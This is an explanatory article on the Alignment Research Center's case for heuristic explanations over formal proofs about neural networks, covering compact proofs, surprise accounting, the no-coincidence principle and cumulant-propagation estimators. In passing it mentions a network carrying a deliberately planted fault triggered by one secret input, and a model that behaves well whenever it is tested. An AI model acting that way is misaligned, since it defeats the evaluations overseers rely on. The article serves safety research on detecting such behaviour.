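# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations as an alternative to formally verifying neural networks

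## Why ARC thinks proofs about large neural networks are unworkable

A heuristic explanation is a best guess about how a neural network behaves, based on the structure researchers have found inside it. The explanation assumes that there is no other structure, and researchers revise it if they find more. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making advanced AI systems safe, proposed replacing mathematical proofs about networks with heuristic explanations. Hilton wrote in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal".

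A proof about a neural network is attractive because it covers every possible input at once. The network turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output through long chains of arithmetic, using numbers (its parameters) that training has set. Developers can test only some of the possible inputs, and a network that behaves well on a billion of them might still behave dangerously on one that nobody tried.

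### What current verifiers can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a particular property. The proof requires an exact description of the system (a model) and an exact statement of the property (a specification). A neural network is already a mathematical function with known parameters, so it serves as its own model. Writing the specification is harder. Engineers can do it for a narrow property, such as that the network still classifies a particular photograph as a truck if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Nobody has a comparable formula for "never acts dangerously", but that is a separate problem, which Hilton's post leaves aside.

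An annual competition shows what verification tools can now do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define each task as a network, a specification and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the regular track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

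Tools of this kind track the range of values that each part of the network can take. If each pixel may vary a little, each value in the first layer may vary within some range, which limits the ranges in the next layer, and so on to the output. If the final ranges rule out a wrong answer, the property holds. If they are too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes tighter ranges for each.

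The high scores are on small problems. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest a year earlier. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler designs, so one proposed benchmark uses vision transformers shrunk to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

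Most of the properties are also local, meaning they concern small changes to one input. One benchmark requires a property to hold across the whole input space, but its networks, which control simple physical systems, have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

### The Compact Proofs experiment

A safety guarantee for a language model would have to be global. Hilton's argument builds on an ARC-funded experiment that attempted a global proof on a very small scale. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to read k whole numbers and output the largest. They then asked whether understanding the network would let them prove its accuracy with less work than checking every input. To understand it, they used mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network's learned parameters into an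 algorithm that people can follow.

In the main setting, the transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It has one layer and one attention head, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The copies all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it and copies whichever gets the most weight, so the model outputs the largest number.

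Every proof in the experiment establishes a statement of the form "the accuracy is at least b". It combines a general argument, that a certain calculation on the parameters never yields more than the true accuracy, with a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They tried 102 strategies, of which these are representative:

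| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, best version | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of one path | 2²¹ | under 0.001% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It uses no understanding and loses no accuracy.

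The cubic proof uses the fact that the network's computation splits into separate paths. Gross and colleagues showed that, for this architecture, it is enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is correct on all the simple sequences related to a given input, it must also be correct on that input. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the value of k. However, the proof cannot certify an input if the network fails on any of its related sequences, so it excludes some inputs that the network gets right.

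A sub-cubic proof is too short to check every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic strategies therefore use the rest of the interpretation, mainly the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. They group together all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for what the network copies from them. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the accuracy it proves by 25 percentage points.

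Proofs save far more computation on longer inputs. With k = 20, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof finished in under two minutes and still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy. So a proof can cover an astronomical number of inputs if the network is simple and people understand it. ARC's objection concerns what happens as the network itself grows.

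### Why short proofs give loose bounds

ARC first argues that a proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network can interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. The parts that an explanation leaves out become error terms. A proof can't assume that these errors cancel, so it has to add up the worst case for each. Ten thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but a proof would have to allow for a total of 10,000.

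A small example shows how a proof loses accuracy this way. Suppose we want the lowest possible value of y + (z − y), where y runs from 0 to 63 and z stays close to zero. The two y's cancel, so the answer is about 0. Minimising the two parts separately is faster, but it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 63 in the second, which gives −63 even though no input has both values. The sub-cubic proofs ran into errors of this sort. Gross and colleagues used their interpretation to identify which quantities barely vary and rearranged the sums accordingly. The rearrangement alone raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

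The table that determines how much attention each number receives is a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation fits this product well. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately, and each error was small. But when they assumed the worst case for how these errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

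Later work has met the same obstacle in a larger model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches a way to generate compact proofs without writing each by hand. It uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that redescribes the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of relatively few features. The proof passes from layer to layer by a simple rule:

error after layer *l* ≤ *K* × (error after layer *l* − 1) + new error in layer *l*

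Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of a single layer. The experiments used small language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method gave informative bounds within single layers of a certain type, but the error terms were too large to give an informative bound on the whole model.

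Other follow-up work has mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares rival accounts of how small networks learn an operation from abstract algebra, and counts an account as better if it yields tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise uses the method to test how accurate and simple an explanation is. This is a worthwhile use, but it does not provide a safety guarantee.

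Gross and colleagues lean towards the view that the trade-off reflects the limits of current understanding, not a limit on proofs themselves. Among proofs of the same type and length, they got tighter bounds for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability matures. They also concede that compression will usually lose something, however good the understanding. Hilton takes the trade-off as a sign that the notion of proof is too strict. The evidence favours Hilton somewhat, because the max-of-k transformer is about as well understood as any transformer, and short proofs about it still give loose bounds. ARC's own estimate for this network, which approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, comes much closer to the true accuracy. But one single-layer network and a few small language models are weak evidence for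 a claim about all large networks.

### Proving that structure is absent

ARC's second, more general argument is that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Such a proof has to rule out every pattern that might be there, whereas pointing to one pattern is enough to show that structure exists.

The digits of π are the simplest of ARC's examples. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts how the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan examined 607 published decimals and found only 44 sevens, when about 61 would be expected by chance. The shortfall could have been a property of π or an ordinary fluctuation. Nearly everyone expects each digit to turn up a tenth of the time in the long run because nobody knows a reason for it to do otherwise, but the lack of a known reason doesn't prove that it will.

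The Collatz conjecture is a similar case. Take any whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. If the odd and even steps fall as they would by chance, the numbers shrink on average, which makes the conjecture very plausible. A proof would have to rule out even a single starting number whose steps depart from chance in a way that keeps it from ever reaching 1. ARC also gives the examples of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that people treat the output as random, and the spread of a gas through a room, where a proof must account for the possibility that the molecules happen to collide in ways that keep the gas in a corner. In 2024 ARC regarded proofs in all of these cases as out of reach.

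The same problem arises inside a network. ARC's example is an image classifier in which an early neuron that responds to curves feeds into a later one that does the same. Anyone who looks at the connection will conclude that the early neuron helps activate the later one. A proof must also rule out an "anti-curve detector", a third neuron that cancels the effect, and every other possible interference. In a large network, most of the proof would consist of ruling out interference that nobody had reason to expect.

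### What AI theorem-proving changes

Hilton made this case in ARC's post before AI systems had proved any famous conjecture. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to headlines in AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator *Math*, they also posted a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI now produces proofs faster than people can digest them, and on November 5 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran an item on mathematicians racing to simplify AI proofs. Because the post predates these events, what follows about its case is analysis, not ARC's own view.

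The Riemann hypothesis bears on the second argument because it too amounts to a claim about missing structure. Suppose each whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, −1 if it has an odd number, and 0 if any prime factor repeats. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the running total of these values grows hardly faster than the square root of how many numbers have been included, much as it would for fair coin tosses. A deep absence of structure therefore now has a proof, which makes "out of reach" a weaker objection than it was in 2024, though it has not disappeared. ARC notes that natural generalisations of the Collatz conjecture are undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle every case, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

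For neural networks, however, the difficulty of finding a proof is only part of the problem. A network with finitely many possible inputs always has a proof of its exact accuracy, which is to check every input by brute force. But it may not have a proof that is both short enough to carry out and tight enough to be useful. A better prover finds such a proof sooner only if one exists.

Some networks probably have no short proof that they meet their specification. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of networks that encode logic puzzles called 3-SAT, built so that a network violates its specification exactly when its puzzle has a solution. Verifying such a network means proving that its puzzle has no solution. Most complexity theorists have long doubted that two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same. If they are different, then for any fixed power of the puzzle's size, some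 unsolvable puzzles have no proof shorter than that, and no verification method can give short proofs for every network that meets its specification. Networks trained on ordinary data may still be easier to verify, because training might favour regular solutions, as it did for max-of-k.

AI does remove more practical obstacles. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the key bottleneck for compact proofs, and AI systems can now do that work. They can also build verification tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier in the 2026 competition, by using Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code for two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than the winner, but the networks it verified were the same small ones.

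The max-of-k transformer would be a good test of how much of the bounds' looseness is due to limited human effort. Its best sub-cubic proofs guarantee about 70% accuracy, while its true accuracy is above 99.9%. If a current AI prover found a proof of the same length that guaranteed 95%, then part of the trade-off that Hilton took as evidence against proofs would be due to how hard people had looked for them. A failed search would be weaker evidence, since it would not show that no such proof exists.

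## How a heuristic explanation works and how it is scored

A heuristic explanation is based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, whereas a proof has to rule out hidden structure. In ARC's simplest example, this assumption gives a best guess of 1/10 for the share of zeros among the digits of π.

Unlike a valid proof, the guess is defeasible, meaning that a later discovery can require revising it even if the original argument contained no mistake. For example, the estimate would change if a mathematician discovered a reason for zeros to be rarer.

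ARC's example of how revision should work is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the exact sum.

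Interpretability researchers already reason like this about neural networks. They accept, without first ruling out an "anti-curve detector", that the earlier of the two curve-detecting neurons helps to activate the later one, but they would change their minds if somebody found such a detector. ARC wants to formalize this reasoning so that a computer could work with explanations that no person understands.

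### The presumption of independence

The rule behind these guesses is the presumption of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

ARC's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%.

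Some revisions are far larger. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 gives a probability of 1 that both are prime for infinitely many x. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. A heuristic probability accounts only for uncertainty due to chance, not for the risk that everyone has overlooked some structure, so even an estimate of 100% can be wrong.

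Pointing out more structure can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with unknown signs. The best guess for their sum is 0. Proving that A is +1 moves the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the first guess was closer. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone who chooses which facts to point out can usually mislead an estimator on purpose. For a safety case, it therefore matters who looks for structure and how thoroughly.

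ARC wants a general heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, much as a proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, estimating two quantities separately and adding the results should give the same answer as estimating their sum directly. They knew of no estimator with all six. In 2024 ARC explored a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but found problems with each way of formalising it and left the question open. Heuristic explanations therefore have no general definition yet, and people still have to judge what the natural default guess is.

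### An estimate for the max-of-k transformer

Researchers can write a heuristic explanation of a particular network without a general theory. While visiting ARC, Wu wrote one in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) for the kind of transformer that Gross and colleagues studied with proofs. Wu's model reads ten different numbers, each from 1 to 64, and is supposed to output the largest. The estimator predicts the model's soft accuracy, the probability it assigns to the right answer, averaged over all inputs.

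The estimator takes each possible largest number in turn and follows the model's calculation from layer to layer. At each step it stores the distribution of a value over all the inputs as ten averages, one for each tenth of the range of outcomes. This rounding is the only approximation it makes for the raw attention scores. The model then divides each position's weight by the total over all ten positions, and at this step the estimator assumes that the terms in the total are independent. It makes the same assumption when it adds up the contributions to each possible answer. A compact proof would have to allow for the worst combination instead.

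The proved bounds below come from Gross and colleagues' models that also read ten numbers:

| Method | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's estimate | 99.992% | 99.990% |
| Cubic proof | at least 91.4% | 99.88% |
| Best sub-cubic proof | at least 67.4% | 99.88% |

The comparison is rough because the proofs concern ordinary accuracy, averaged over 151 models whose inputs may contain repeated numbers, while Wu estimated the soft accuracy of a single model. Still, the difference is large, and Wu's calculation took about three seconds.

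The accuracy of a model that is almost always right is easy to estimate, since a guess of 100% would be nearly correct. Its average probability of a wrong answer is harder to estimate. The true value was 0.010% and the estimate implies 0.008%, about a fifth too low. Wu also ran a more demanding test on 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every parameter. The estimates tracked the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimating reliability is more dangerous in a safety assessment than underestimating it. A lower bound from a proof can't be too high, though it can be too low to be useful.

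### Surprise accounting

Researchers also need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. For a proof, ARC looks at its length and at how tight its bound is. For a heuristic explanation, Hilton combines two similar quantities into a single score in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The first term counts the unexplained coincidences in the system that the explanation depends on. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. Christiano and colleagues had sketched a cruder version that used the length of the explanation as the first term. They wanted to capture the idea that checking every case is a poor explanation because it replaces one big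 coincidence with many small ones.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The eight inputs all feed into the circuit's top and bottom halves. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, arranged in layers of four, two and one, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

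| Explanation | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads. The first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to specify because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs, so each TRUE output is now less surprising.

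The next explanation compares the two halves wire by wire. Where the eight inputs enter, a wire has a NOT gate in one half exactly when the matching wire in the other half has none. On all later wires, the halves have NOT gates in the same places. The values in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The correlation is −0.5 after one layer of gates, then −0.25, and −0.125 at the final gate. The explanation uses one bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires, including the pair that enters the final gate.

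Hilton leaves it to the reader to show why the correlation halves at each layer. Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. A gate with inputs *a* and *b* then outputs

(*a* + *b* + *s*(1 − *ab*)) / 2

where *s* is +1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate. The matching gate in the other half follows the same formula with *a′*, *b′* and *s′*. Both outputs average zero over random gates, so their correlation is the average of their product. Nobody has pointed out a pattern in the AND and OR gates yet, so the explanation treats *s* and *s′* as independent coin tosses, and every term that contains either of them averages to zero. That leaves the average of (*a* + *b*)(*a′* + *b′*) / 4. The correlation between *a* and *a′* is ρ, as is the correlation between *b* and *b′*, while *a* is unrelated to *b′* and *b* to *a′*. The result is (ρ + ρ) / 4 = ρ/2.

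At the final gate, both inputs are FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125) / 4, or 0.21875, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. The total is only 0.08 bits better than before, because adding 15 bits of pattern reduced surprise by about 15 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates becomes useful once we notice that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. These seven pairs add seven bits to the explanation. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the output is no longer surprising, and in this case the explanation is also a proof.

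Having built the circuit, Hilton knew that a better explanation was unlikely. The circuit involves 45 yes-or-no choices: AND or OR for each of 15 gates, and NOT or no NOT on each of their 30 input wires. Hilton chose the top half at random and then fixed the rest to match. He had to fix seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the agreement between the two wires into the final gate, and the choice of OR for that gate, which makes 7 + 14 + 1 + 1 = 23 choices. The score of the best explanation equals the number of choices that somebody had to fix to produce the behaviour. When an explanation's score matches that number, there is no reason to expect a better one.

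For a trained network, the corresponding budget is roughly the number of parameters, because training set their values. Wu had not calculated the max-of-k explanation's score but strongly suspected that it exceeded this budget. So although the explanation gives an accurate estimate, nobody has shown that it is a good explanation by ARC's standard.

### Problems with the scoring

The circuit example starts from a fact that anyone can check, that the output is always TRUE. A commenter on Hilton's post pointed out that safety researchers usually start from a hope, such as that a model never does some bad thing, and asked what they would score in that case. Hilton suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling supports, for example that the bad thing happens less than once in a million times. Researchers would find the best explanation for that claim and use it to estimate how likely the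 bad thing is. In the circuit, the best explanation for "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" is probably the same 23-bit one, which shows that the output is TRUE on all inputs. This approach works only if the best explanation of ordinary behaviour also covers the rare case. The explanation might miss a deliberately planted fault that one secret input triggers.

Another commenter asked how the method differs from minimum description length, a principle for choosing the model that allows the shortest description of some data. Hilton answered that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a trivial circuit that always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting scores explanations of why the given circuit, with all its gates, behaves as it does.

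In the most serious objection, the commenter asked why the final OR gate takes only one bit to specify, when an explanation might also have to specify which gate it refers to. Hilton replied that the number of bits depends on a reference class, the set of circuits that might have turned up instead. The example assumes that every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and that every wire has an even chance of having a NOT. If the reference class instead contained all 16 possible two-input gates in equal numbers, specifying the OR would take four bits.

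Hilton conceded that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary. He said this is one obstacle to formalising both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting, and that a paper then in preparation would not resolve it. The choice hardly matters for this circuit, because three extra bits would still leave the full explanation far ahead. It matters more for a trained network, because there is no agreed list of the networks that could have occurred instead. Scores can still rank explanations that use the same reference class, but ARC also wants explanations that combine several classes, and scoring those remains partly a matter of judgement.

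### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that there is an explanation to find. If a network could behave safely or dangerously by pure coincidence, searching for structure would not explain its behavior. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The reason need not be a proof. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving remainder 1, and mathematicians found a heuristic explanation many decades later.

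The principle does not cover every unlikely event. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are about a thousand of them, so about ten should occur by chance and need no other explanation.

The evidence for the principle comes mostly from mathematical experience. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition, they might accept bad arguments too. Number theory is also a more favourable setting than neural networks, because its conjectures are short statements about simple objects, while a large network has billions of parameters.

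To make the principle precise enough to test, ARC used reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. In a random reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, it would be a coincidence if no input ending in *n* zeros produced an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. With *n* = 10, about a thousand inputs would be expected to do so, and the chance that none does is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴. A circuit can also have this property for a simple reason, for example if it just flips every bit.

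ARC conjectures that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short hint about its structure and checks for a particular property. For every circuit with the property, some hint would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint would. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The remaining 1% allows the program to accept some circuits that only look as if they might have the property, so it checks heuristic arguments rather than proofs.

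An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that always output 1. It failed because many random circuits do that, and because a checker could try a few inputs without looking at the circuit's structure. ARC thinks the current version, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If someone refuted it, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction.

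Later work has not settled the conjecture, but *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of it implies arbitrarily stronger versions. Refuting one of those versions would therefore show that the conjecture or the assumption is false.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved from circuits to neural networks. A coincidence is surprising only against a background of randomness, so they asked when a very wide network with random parameters behaves like a random function. The answer depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its incoming total. If two inputs are uncorrelated when they reach a layer, their correlation at the next layer is

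(average of σ)² / (average of σ²)

with averages taken over a standard bell curve. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this comes to 1/π, or about 0.32. Over many layers the correlation climbs towards 1, so the network responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. For tanh, an S-shaped function that averages zero, correlations fade and the outputs become nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, for nonlinear activation functions, an average of zero is exactly the condition required. Subtracting a constant from ReLU also meets it.

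Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a neural version of the conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs, each +1 or −1, and *n* outputs. The coincidence to be explained is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, however, this isn't rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. The checker would have to accept all of those networks while accepting at most 1% of random networks overall. If the property were instead that no input makes a given half of the outputs all negative, it would be as outrageous a coincidence as ARC's. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true, and their theorem concerns random networks, not trained ones.

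Even if the principle holds for trained networks, so that an explanation exists, finding it could be impractical. In 2025 ARC moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network will output.

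## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

In 2024 ARC planned to find heuristic explanations by writing a generic explanation with many adjustable numbers, then tuning those numbers to minimise total surprise. The tuning would use gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, and the explanation would develop alongside the network.

This plan gave ARC no way to tell when its methods were good enough, so in 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as a benchmark. Sampling runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. Anyone can check whether another method is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is also weak at detecting the rare events that matter most for safety, because an event that happens once in a billion inputs takes about a billion runs to observe.

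ARC illustrates the possible gain over sampling with a catastrophe detector, a classifier that outputs 1 when a model's action is catastrophic. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million.

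### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that understanding structure always lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. Take a type of network with weights θ. The matching sampling principle holds that there is an estimator for that type and, for every θ, an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. Given θ, π and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

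- Its running time is of order 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass means running the network on one input.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, sampling runs the network 10,000 times and has a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, *c*, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random values of *c*. This works since a short explanation can't contain the answers for every value of *c*.

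"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen cases resemble observed ones. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must instead estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for *n* = 20, because it has no structural reason to connect those 100 inputs with the rest. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but the estimator can't give 1 as its estimate without that explanation.

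This strictness is meant to guard against a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it. To argue that a mechanistic estimator should keep up with sampling despite this restriction, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that seems likely to output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. By the no-coincidence principle, a difference too large to be chance has a structural cause. For example, several gates may share inputs, which makes their values correlated, and π can describe the correlation.

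Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations might give 1 for no deeper reason. Once π identifies the ten bits, the estimator can still check every combination. If it has time for only 512, it can use those results and assume that half of the rest give 1, which is slightly better than sampling. In cases with so little structure, ARC hopes only to match sampling. It expects a method that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure. That expectation is the reason for the whole programme, but it is still an unproven intuition.

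### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main estimation method passes a statistical summary through the network instead of actual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones describe how three or more values vary together in ways that covariances don't capture.

The method is easiest to follow in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function. Suppose the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The weighted sum at a first-layer neuron then also follows a bell curve, with variance σ² equal to the sum of the neuron's squared weights. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, the weights alone determine the neuron's average output,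 which is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Later layers are harder because neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and ReLU outputs do not follow bell curves. The estimator works out each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, keeping only those up to a chosen order. The first-order cumulant of the output is the estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes the general pattern as alternating "deduction" steps, which carry out part of the calculation exactly, with "projection" steps, which simplify the result before it grows too large.

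The available compute limits how many orders the estimator can keep. For a layer of 256 neurons, the table of variances and covariances has 65,536 entries, while the third-order table has about 16.8 million.

### Results on random networks

In a 2024 experiment, before it adopted the new yardstick, ARC tried to estimate the probability that small language models would produce outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, beat naive sampling but not methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output. ARC then turned to simpler networks, where it could work out the theory.

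The first problem ARC solved under the new standard concerns random half-spaces. Given *k* random planes through the centre of a sphere and a chosen side of each, the task is to estimate what share of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and, after each, replaces the growing formula with the simple polynomial that best approximates it. The algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach estimates the share of possible solutions that satisfy a random logic puzzle, and the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing one entry from each row and column.

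The strongest result is for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares sampling with cumulant propagation on MLPs with *n* neurons per layer. To reach an error of ε, sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² and ARC's best algorithm takes time of order *n*/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows with the network's width. The guarantee holds when the number of layers is fixed and the width is large enough.

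ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With the computation that sampling would use for *N* inputs, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30% of the true value. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's programs often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

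A public contest made clear that ARC's algorithms are weaker on deeper networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited competitors to improve on these algorithms. Contestants are given the weights of a random MLP and must estimate its average output within a fixed compute budget. The networks had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in the warm-up round and 32 hidden layers in Phase 1.

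AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and only 16 layers, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Both budgets allowed roughly 65,000 forward passes. Submissions for Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026.

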